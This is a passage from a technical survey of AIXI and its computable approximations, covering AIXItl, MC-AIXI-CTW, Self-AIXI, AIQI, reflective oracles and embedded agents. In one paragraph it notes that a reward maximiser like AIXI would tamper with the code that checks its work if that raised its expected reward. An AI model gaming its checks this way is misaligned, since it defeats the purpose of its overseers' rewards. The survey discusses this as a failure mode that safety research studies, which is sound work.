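1. Generate every string of P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Run every remaining program on the history so far, for at most t steps. If a program does not finish, set its claim to 0.
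4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the percept, and return to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program could always be selected by claiming an enormous reward for an arbitrary action. A claim of 0 is never too high, because rewards are not negative.

Programs with useful claims do exist. A program can approximate the highest achievable value from below, stop after a fixed time, and output its current lower bound with the corresponding action. It is easy to prove that this never overstates the value. (This works after any history because Hutter does not divide the value by the history's probability.)

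### What AIXItl guarantees

Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per action, and has a proof of validity of at most P bits. AIXItl takes on the order of 2ˡ · t steps per action, and its initial search for proofs takes on the order of P² · 2ᴾ steps.

If l is 100 and each program runs for a millisecond, one action takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program has to contain the program and is therefore usually much longer than l bits. With P = 1,000, the search needs about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Memory use also grows, because AIXItl keeps a separate working tape for each program so that the program can continue where it left off.

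The theorem does not cover programs that act well but cannot justify a high estimate of their expected reward. A chess program may find strong moves without being able to prove, within t steps, any useful bound on its expected reward. Hutter doubts that beyond a certain level of complexity a program can find good actions without some process of justification, but he concedes that this process may not yield a provable estimate in reasonable time.

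AIXItl can also earn less than the claimed value because it can switch programs at every step. Suppose one program starts a project and correctly claims 0.9, since it would finish the project at the next step and collect the reward. At that step, it runs out of computing time and its claim falls to 0. AIXItl switches to another program, which claims 0.1 for abandoning the project, and earns 0.1. A third program would have taken a safe reward of 0.5 at the start. AIXItl followed the highest claim at both steps but earned less than the third program would have.

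A stronger requirement would prevent this for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Each program would need a proof that its claim never exceeds the expected immediate reward plus its own expected claim at the next step, with the claim set to 0 at the end of the lifetime. Switching to a program with a higher claim could then only raise the expected total, so AIXItl's expected reward would always be at least what it claimed.

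AIXItl approaches AIXI as all three limits grow. After any history, the highest claimed value converges to the highest achievable value, and a program whose claimed value is within ε of the achievable one must take an action that loses at most ε. But the limits needed can differ from one history to the next. For any fixed limits, AIXItl is an ordinary program that always halts, so by the diagonal argument it cannot be ε-optimal at every history if ε is small enough.

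Giving AIXItl more computation does little to weaken this argument. AIXItl's code is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of l · t · P. Raising l from 100 to 200 multiplies the running time by 2¹⁰⁰ but adds only about one bit to the code. The environment designed to defeat AIXItl therefore loses little of its weight in the mixture.

### The best program for a given machine

AIXItl takes 2ˡ times as long as the programs it competes with, so it could not run on the machine for which those programs were written. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) instead fix the machine first and call a program *bounded optimal* if no other program that runs on that machine has a higher expected value in the given environments.

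Such a program always exists if the machine has finite memory. With b bits of program memory, the machine can run at most 2ᵇ programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected value.

A program's value depends partly on how long it takes to compute, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct decision, and the reward loses 5 percent of its value each second. A program that takes one second and is right 70 percent of the time then earns more on average than one that takes ten seconds and is right 95 percent of the time.

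| Machine | Quick program | Careful program |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Five times faster | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The quick program is better on the first machine and the careful one on the second. Under an ideal that ignores computing time, the careful program would always be better.

Finding the best program can be much harder than running it. For example, suppose the environment contains a logical formula with 1,000 variables, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it immediately outputs values that make the formula true. If such values exist, a program that prints them is best, and it needs hardly any time. But the designer has to solve the formula to find that program, and no known method does this efficiently for all formulas. Trying every assignment would take about 10³⁰¹ tests. If the environment is the universal mixture, the designer may not even be able to compare two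 candidate programs, for the same reason that no program can check a table of AIXI's actions.

Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any program does on the original machine. AIXItl has a similar guarantee, with a factor of about 2ˡ, but it concerns the values that programs claim they will achieve rather than the values they actually achieve.

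### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness, Ng and colleagues took a more practical approach in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), with an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. Its 2009 preprint divides AIXI into learning and planning, and replaces each with an existing algorithm.

*Context-tree weighting* replaces the universal mixture. It writes the history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A context tree specifies how many recent bits matter in each situation. One tree may use only the last bit, while another may look at the last three if the last bit is 1. For each context, the algorithm counts how often 0 and 1 have followed. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability of another 1 as

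(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

Since nobody knows the right tree in advance, the algorithm averages over all trees up to some depth D and gives more weight to simpler ones. There are already 458,330 trees of depth five or less. The algorithm does not need to list them, because it can calculate the average recursively. Let K(s) be the probability that the simple counting rule gives to all the bits seen so far in context s. The mixture for that context is then

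P(s) = ½ · K(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s)

Here the contexts 0s and 1s each extend s one bit further back, and at depth D the mixture is just K(s). Each new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent history, so an update takes time proportional to D.

The effect is easy to check for D = 1, where there are two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit. Both begin with weight ½. After the eight bits 01010101 (preceded by a 1), the second tree has 70 times the weight of the first.

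This mixture still learns to predict well if the true environment is one of its trees. For a tree with L contexts, the excess log loss after n bits is at most roughly the length of the tree's description plus (L/2) · log₂ n, so the average excess per bit goes to 0. As with AIXI, this applies only to the actions the agent actually takes.

The guarantee no longer covers all computable environments. If a door opens at step 1,000 because the agent pressed a button at step 3, and nothing in between shows that it did, a tree that looks back only a hundred bits cannot represent the connection. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the agent, says that it largely preserves AIXI's generality. This is true in that the programmer does not have to describe the environment to the agent, but the agent can learn a far smaller class of environments than AIXI can.

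*Monte Carlo tree search* replaces exact finite-depth planning. The agent imagines many possible futures, drawing each percept from its current predictions, and keeps an average of the total reward that followed each action. To decide which action to try in the next imagined future, it adds a bonus for actions it has tried less often. In a simple version the score of an action is

average reward + √(ln n / nₐ)

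where n is the number of trials so far and nₐ the number that used this action. Suppose one action has an average of 0.6 after 90 trials and another has 0.5 after 10. Their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next.

With unlimited trials, the estimates converge to those of exact planning at the same depth. The truncation bound then applies relative to the best policy for the context-tree mixture, but it does not limit the distance from AIXI. With a few hundred trials, there is no useful bound.

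Biased rock-paper-scissors, one of the agent's test problems, shows why it needs both parts. The opponent plays rock again if it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. Against random play, every move has an expected payoff of 0, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. But scissors loses to rock one time in three, and the agent can then win the next round for certain with paper. An agent that plays this way is in the winning position in a quarter of its rounds, so it averages ¼ per round. To do this, it has to learn the opponent's habit and look at least two rounds ahead.

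The test problems also include Kuhn poker, a three-card game with hidden information, and a 4×4 grid on which the agent must find a goal. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, MC-AIXI-CTW can perform optimally on both of these and on rock-paper-scissors, where the optimal average reward is ¼. But they say it needs orders of magnitude more computation than they could use when they reran it with 40 to 200 simulated futures per action. Four rounds of rock-paper-scissors can go 6,561 ways, and 200 simulations cover at most about 3 percent of them.

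### Agents that predict their own actions

Planning is the more expensive part of MC-AIXI-CTW, and an agent can avoid most of it by learning to predict its own behaviour. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, which has a mixture ξ of environments and a second mixture ζ of policies. The second mixture predicts what the agent itself will do. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action a that maximises

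Q(a) = the expected value in ξ of taking a now and then acting as ζ predicts

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as replacing an exhaustive search over future actions with self-prediction. The agent predicts its own actions using ζ, a mixture over policies. Each decision improves on the predicted policy by one step, and ζ then learns from the improved decisions. Self-AIXI avoids the exhaustive search, but it is still uncomputable if its mixtures cover all computable environments and policies.

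The original convergence proof has gaps. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that the proof assumes Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ but does not construct a class for which this is true.

Even with a suitable class, Self-AIXI may fail to improve. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.1 and "down" gives 0, except that every third down in a row gives 1. If ζ predicts that the agent will almost always go up, a first down seems worse than going up, because the agent expects to go up again before the third down. So it goes up, which confirms the prediction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that planning further ahead does not remove this problem. For any fixed number of planning steps, the agent fails to converge to the best long-term policy in some computable environment with some universal machine.

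Kim and Lee add random exploration. With probability τ, the agent ignores its estimate and picks a random action. In the example, it sometimes goes down twice by chance, sees that a third down gives reward 1, and takes it. As ζ learns this, the agent comes to prefer a second down after a first, and eventually the first down too. Kim and Lee prove that this version of Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that its loss eventually stays below ε, where ε depends on τ. Their proof drops the original proof's technical assumption about actions the agent does not normally take, but still requires the agent's policy to be in its own class.

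The agent *AIQI* learns to predict its own future reward directly from the history and a proposed action, without modeling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It is the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically ε-optimal in general environments.

When AIQI predicts the total reward over the next H steps, it can check the prediction only after those steps have passed. Kim and Lee therefore use N separate predictors in rotation, so that each receives the result of its last prediction before it predicts again. For a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their theorem requires predictions over 66 steps, at least 104 predictors, and a random action at most once in a thousand steps.

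The theorem also has a *grain of truth* condition, which requires the predictors to give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's own policy, and therefore on the predictors themselves. No program can satisfy this condition in every computable environment, because it would then be asymptotically ε-optimal in all of them, which is impossible for a program when ε is small.

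AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching other policies. In a simplified form of Kim and Lee's counterexample, an agent faces a task with several steps. It receives a reward of 1 if it takes action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 but later deviates, and 0.2 if it starts with any other action. Suppose the record comes from a policy that completes the task in only 10 percent of its attempts. AIQI then predicts a reward of 0.1 for starting with action 1 and 0.2 for the alternative, so it chooses the alternative. An agent with a model of the environment could work out from the same record that taking action 1 at every step earns a reward of 1.

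In their experiments, Kim and Lee used context-tree weighting as the predictor and compared the resulting agent, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW. Given the same computing time, AIQI-CTW did better on all three test problems, in eight runs of each.

The comparison gave AIQI-CTW an advantage. Because it decides much faster, it interacted with each environment for 100,000 steps, while MC-AIXI-CTW had only 10,000. In rock-paper-scissors, the settings also kept MC-AIXI-CTW's rate of random actions above 95 percent for its first 5,000 steps. The experiments do not test the theorem, because they used only as many predictors as there were steps in the prediction, which is fewer than the proof requires.

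### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can approximate the universal mixture if it is trained on suitable data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on universal machines and trained networks to predict the output.

The method trains the network to minimize log loss, which is −log₂ q when the network gave probability q to the symbol that came next. If 1 follows a certain string three quarters of the time in the training data, the network minimizes its average loss after that string by giving 1 a probability of ¾. In general, the best possible network reproduces the conditional probabilities of the source. If the source is a universal machine with random input, those are the probabilities of Solomonoff's prior. The network does not have to store a list of programs or run them when it predicts.

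Nobody can wait for every random program to finish, so in practice the source is a time-limited version of the prior, which is computable. The network also has finite capacity, and training may not find its best settings. Even perfect training minimises only the average loss over the source. If a pattern requires one particular program of 60 bits, it appears about once in 10¹⁸ samples. The network will probably never see that pattern in training, so its success on such patterns depends on how well it generalises. Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments suggest that data from universal machines do help networks learn general prediction strategies, but there is no theorem on how much such data help.

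A predictor still has to be turned into an agent. *From AGI to ASI* combines these results with Self-AIXI and AIQI, which show that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work. The paper suggests that training a large language model on internet text can be seen as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and that developers could add explicit planning to the model. It describes these arguments as incomplete and inconclusive, and leaves open how far current agent software or further training with rewards provides that planning.

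### Whether capable agents approximate AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI mainly as an upper bound on machine intelligence. The bound holds for the Legg–Hutter score, which AIXI maximizes by definition, but not for performance in a single environment. For example, a program written for chess can beat an AIXI that has never seen the game, because the program starts with knowledge that AIXI must acquire.

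Some researchers who study AIXI make the stronger prediction that agents trained to pursue rewards over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They acknowledge that this claim needs a more rigorous argument and that they do not know how close the convergence would be.

The claim is too easy to satisfy as it stands. Results on dogmatic priors show that every computable policy, including doing nothing, is nearly optimal under some universal mixture. Saying "some version of AIXI" therefore rules out very little unless one specifies the universal machine that defines the mixture. A testable claim would specify the machine, or at least a class of machines, and predict behaviour that other kinds of agents would not show.

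Critics doubt that the ideal explains anything about practical agents. Any agent that runs on a computer is a single program, so if it averages over several models or prefers simple ones, it does so by computable means, and these methods work or fail for reasons that don't depend on the ideal. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as a rule that weights the advice of every possible player by past results, but the player isn't following that rule, and the rule doesn't explain the player's strength.

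Defenders of approximating an ideal agent cite chess programs. Perfect play requires searching the whole game tree, which no computer can finish. Yet programs that search part of the tree and estimate the rest play very well, and their design is based on the ideal. Knowing the ideal can also help designers find faults. If MC-AIXI-CTW fails at a task, its designers know which simplifications to suspect, and can try a deeper context tree or more simulated futures.

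The critics reply that one ideal can have many approximations, some good and some useless, and that knowing the ideal isn't enough to tell them apart. For example, the series 4 · (1 − ⅓ + ⅕ − …) converges to π, but its first ten terms give 3.04. John Machin's formula from 1706 also converges to π, but it combines two other series, and the first three terms of each give 3.1416.

AIXItl converges to AIXI as its limits on time and program length grow, but with programs of up to l = 100 bits it could not choose a single action within the age of the universe. MC-AIXI-CTW learns small games on an ordinary computer, but with a fixed tree depth it would not converge to AIXI even with unlimited simulations. Its success depends on two existing algorithms, one developed for data compression and the other for game playing, which it combines according to a plan taken from AIXI.

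Bounded optimality avoids part of the objection because it compares only programs that the machine can run. But it doesn't provide a way to find the best one, so designers still need practical methods for that.

A separate objection is that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. AIXI's goal is the reward itself, whereas developers use rewards to produce some behaviour they want, such as writing correct code. The difference matters if an agent can raise its reward by tampering with the code that checks its work, but not in a simple computer game where it can raise its score only by playing well. AIXI would tamper with the code if doing so had the highest expected reward, and the developers would regard that as a failure.

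On this view, practical agents need not become more like AIXI as they become more capable. Developers currently train models on human text and then reward them on limited tasks whose results they can check. They have a reason to keep doing this as models improve, because an agent that ignores the purpose of its rewards is less useful to them. Researchers who use AIXI to study safety accept that rewards are an imperfect signal, and they see this as a reason to study AIXI, since it shows what a very capable reward maximiser would do. They intend to test their conclusions on systems built from language models.

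## Environments that contain the agent or others like it

AIXI averages over lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. An environment that contains a second AIXI, whose actions affect what the first one sees, is therefore outside this class and has no weight in the first one's mixture. On-policy value convergence then doesn't apply, so neither agent is guaranteed to learn to predict the other accurately.

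### Best responses outside the class

Replacing both AIXIs with ordinary programs does not by itself fix this. If each program predicts the other by running it, the simulations nest without end and neither program ever acts. Each program can instead start with a prior over a class of policies and learn which one the other follows. But a best response to a mixture of those policies may not belong to the class, so if both programs choose best responses, each may face a policy that it had ruled out.

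*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players receive ¾ if both cooperate and ¼ if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 1 and the other 0. The class contains the policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A best response to any mixture of these policies is also one of them. After the first defection both players defect forever, so a player only has to choose when to defect first.

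This changes if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a player gives weight 0.9 to a policy that always defects, almost 0.1 to tit-for-tat, and a negligible amount to the rest. Defecting in round 1 is then worth about 0.296 and cooperating about 0.278. If the first player defects and the other cooperates in round 1, the other is almost certainly playing tit-for-tat, so it will defect once in reply and then cooperate for as long as the first player does. Cooperating from round 2 onwards is worth 0.675, compared with 0.25 for defecting forever. The best response is to defect once and then cooperate, which no policy in the class does.

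We could add this policy to the class too, but that changes the other player's beliefs and so its best response, which may again be missing from the class. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop and conclude that the class has to be a fixed point that already contains the best responses to its own mixtures. The class of all policies meets this condition, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

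### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players with such a class can learn to play close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. Kalai and Lehrer considered infinitely repeated games in which all players know their own payoffs, see every action, and play a best response to their beliefs. If each player's prior gives positive weight to what the others actually do, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε above 0.

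They called this condition a *grain of truth*. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for priors over the class. For two decades, researchers knew only small examples such as the one above, and several theorems suggested that large classes were impossible.

### Reflective oracles

The solution uses a *reflective oracle*, a device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where T can flip coins and consult the same oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If T may run forever without an output, the oracle answers as if the missing probability belonged to one or more of the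 possible outputs.

The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a machine might query the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the oracle may randomise.

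The original proof that a reflective oracle exists gives no method for finding one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe a search that converges to one:

1. List all possible questions. At level k, assign an answer probability to each of the first k questions, rounded to a grid that gets finer as k grows.
2. Run the machines in those questions for k steps with these answers, and check whether the outputs so far contradict any answer.
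3. If there is no contradiction, extend the assignment to level k + 1. If every extension leads to a contradiction, go back and try another assignment.

Each level has only finitely many assignments, so the search can revise it only finitely often. The assignments settle level by level, so the resulting oracle is limit computable.

A reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem, even though it can answer questions about machines that may never stop. If it did, a machine could use it to work out how this limit-computable oracle answers a question about the machine itself, and then do the opposite with certainty, which would make the oracle's answer wrong.

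### A class that contains its own best policies

Each reflective oracle defines a class consisting of all policies and environments that a machine with access to it can produce. The oracle fills in any missing probability, so every machine defines probabilities that sum to one. A program can therefore list the whole class, which is impossible for the class of computable environments, and the weighted average of the listed environments is also in the class.

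The best policy for such a mixture belongs to it as well. With the oracle's help, a machine can calculate the values of two actions A and B to any precision, by the same truncation that works for known environments. Ties would defeat an ordinary program, but the oracle offers a way around them. One constructs a machine that outputs A with probability

½ + ½ · (V(A) − V(B))

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds ½. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but then either action is best. The agent never has to find out whether there was a tie.

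Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein conclude that the class contains every computable policy, as well as a best policy for the mixture defined by each lower semicomputable prior over its environments. These best policies usually randomise when actions tie. Deterministic best policies also exist but are typically not in the class. The randomisation prevents the diagonal argument from applying to the class. A hostile environment can also query the oracle about what the agent will do, but when the agent is indifferent, each query returns an independent random answer, so the answers don't reveal which action the agent will take.

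If the oracle is limit computable, then every policy in the class is too, including these best ones. But for some ordinary universal mixtures, no exactly best policy is limit computable.

### What the players converge to

If all players know the game and each other's policies, the class contains a Nash equilibrium for every computable game. This equilibrium is subgame perfect because each player's policy is also a best response after histories that never occur. The results are weaker for players who have to learn these things.

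Bayesian players who do not know the game can get stuck in suboptimal play. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The first then wins ⅔ of the rounds and the second wins ⅓. Either could win every round by predicting the other, but with a suitable dogmatic prior, each expects to earn almost nothing after any deviation. Both correctly predict what will happen if they continue, but since neither deviates, neither learns what would happen if they did. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use an example of this kind to show that a grain of truth is not enough to prevent this.

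Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. If every player uses it over the class of oracle environments, for any ε above 0, the probability that a player's policy is an ε-best response at step t converges to 1 as t grows. The players don't need to know that the others exist, since each treats the rest of the game as its environment. Limit-computable policies can achieve this convergence in every computable game. The resulting equilibrium need not be subgame perfect, because players do not learn how the others would respond to actions they never see.

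### What the 2025 paper adds

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, fills a gap in the 2016 paper, which claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to Bayesian players in known games but did not construct the required class of policies or prove the claim. The new paper constructs a policy in the class that gives every other policy in the class at least a fixed positive weight. Players who use this policy to predict each other satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and need not assume that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, such players end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability if they care almost only about the present round.

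Wyeth and his co-authors also extend the limit-computable oracle from two output symbols to any finite number, so players can have different sets of actions. They supply the class of policies that the original convergence proof for Self-AIXI assumed, though Self-AIXI may still explore too little.

The paper also explains why the older impossibility theorems do not apply. John Nachbar proved that, for a large class of repeated games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once. One condition, roughly, is that for every randomising policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class always takes an action to which the randomising policy gives at least a fixed positive probability. The oracle class violates this condition because it contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th machine would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy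 in the class appears somewhere in the list of machines, and at the step matching its position, this policy gives zero probability to the action it takes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if the payoffs change by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, players randomise only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and random changes almost never leave the values equal. The oracle class is countable, so it cannot represent arbitrary changes of this kind. The oracle can also fill in missing probability so that the expected values are exactly equal.

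The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is the hardest to defend. Reflective oracles can differ in how they randomise and fill in missing probability, so players with different oracles might not predict each other correctly. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor find it hard to justify a shared oracle for players in general. They consider a shared oracle more plausible for an agent that predicts itself, and speculate that it may fit members of a common culture.

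### When the agent models its own actions

A real agent is part of its own environment, which adds to the difficulty posed by other players. AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts, like a person playing a video game who knows that the game is not simulating them. An obvious change is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and predict it with Solomonoff's prior. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, *joint AIXI*, which plans like AIXI but gets its percept probabilities from the combined sequence.

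Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1. AIXI's usual mixture learns this environment whatever the actions are, because it contains the hypothesis "copy the action", which does not have to predict the actions themselves. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must predict the actions as well as the percepts. AIXI-like agents are not computable, so their actions may follow no pattern that any hypothesis captures.

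Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the probabilities by Solomonoff normalisation removes the failure for every deterministic environment that never ends. It follows that joint AIXI's error in the copying environment is to keep giving weight to the possibility that no percept will come, not to keep expecting the wrong percept. Under the usual definition of value, this weight counts as a chance of death. Whether normalisation also helps in random environments is an open question.

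In their negative theorem, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the prediction method can fail for the worst possible sequence of actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, so they have not proved that the agent fails. They regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent approach to embeddedness, because the agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Its main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat an agent that improves its own program.

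### Universes in place of environments

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with *universes*. A universe gives the probability of each next action and each next percept, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent has a mixture ρ of universes and updates the weights after both its own actions and its percepts. It maximises expected reward using ρ(e | h, a), in which the action a counts as evidence about which universe the agent is in.

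Whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's can change its best action in a game against a copy of itself. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and the other player 0. If the agent thinks the other player cooperates with probability q regardless of its own choice, the expected value of cooperating is 2q and that of defecting is 1 + 2q, so it defects. If it instead thinks the other player makes the same choice as itself with probability s, the expected values are 2s for cooperating and 3 − 2s for defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above ¾. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning, which counts only what an action causes, *causal* decision theory, and the second *evidential* decision theory.

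The result depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent acts exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent if the prior treats its policy and its surroundings as independent. They also prove that a prior based on program length always links the two. For instance, describing two players that run the same 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two that run unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. But the link may be too weak to make s exceed ¾, so the theorem alone does not guarantee cooperation.

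If ρ gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions of both actions and percepts become accurate along the actual history. In repeated games, agents that use ρ approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs and no observation contradicts those beliefs. An agent's beliefs about actions it does not take may still be wrong, so a different policy might earn more reward.

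Meulemans and colleagues obtain a class with the necessary grain of truth by adapting the reflective oracle to universes. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about ρ itself. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign the probability of non-halting machines to arbitrary outputs. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead rather than over an infinite future.

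### Whether "best" is still well defined

The best policy is still well defined when the environment contains other agents, as long as their policies are fixed. Those policies and the game together determine the probability of each percept after every history and action, so they form an ordinary environment. The existence theorem therefore applies, even if no program can simulate the other agents. An environment can also overwrite the agent's program. If it does so at step 10, we can describe it as an environment that ignores the agent's actions from then on, and the best policy takes this into account during the first nine steps.

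The definition fails when percepts depend on the agent's program other than through its actions. Suppose the environment reads the agent's policy before the first step and finds the first step n at which it would press a button. The agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/n at step 1, or 0 if it would never press the button. Pressing later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best. Discounting does not help, because the reward arrives immediately even when it depends on what the policy would do much later. Two policies that agree for a thousand steps can therefore differ greatly in value, so the continuity that the existence proof needs is lost.

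A policy can also be best from the start without being best later, which cannot happen in an ordinary environment. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 at step 1 if the policy would press a button at step 2 after receiving that reward, and 0 otherwise. At step 2, pressing the button gives a reward of 0 and not pressing it gives ½. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that presses the button gets a total discounted reward of 1, and one that never presses it gets 0.45. But once the policy has received the reward of 1, not pressing the button is better.

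The best response that Meulemans and colleagues define exists if ρ gives every possible history and action positive probability. The conditional probabilities of ρ then form an ordinary environment in which the agent's policy is best, but this makes it best only relative to ρ. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing the agent's prior or planning method changes its policy, and therefore the true universe. They suggest comparing two agents' prediction errors by placing each in the same surroundings in turn. If the surroundings contain copies of the agent, one must also decide whether to replace the copies. In the game against a copy, that decision determines whether cooperating or defecting earns more.
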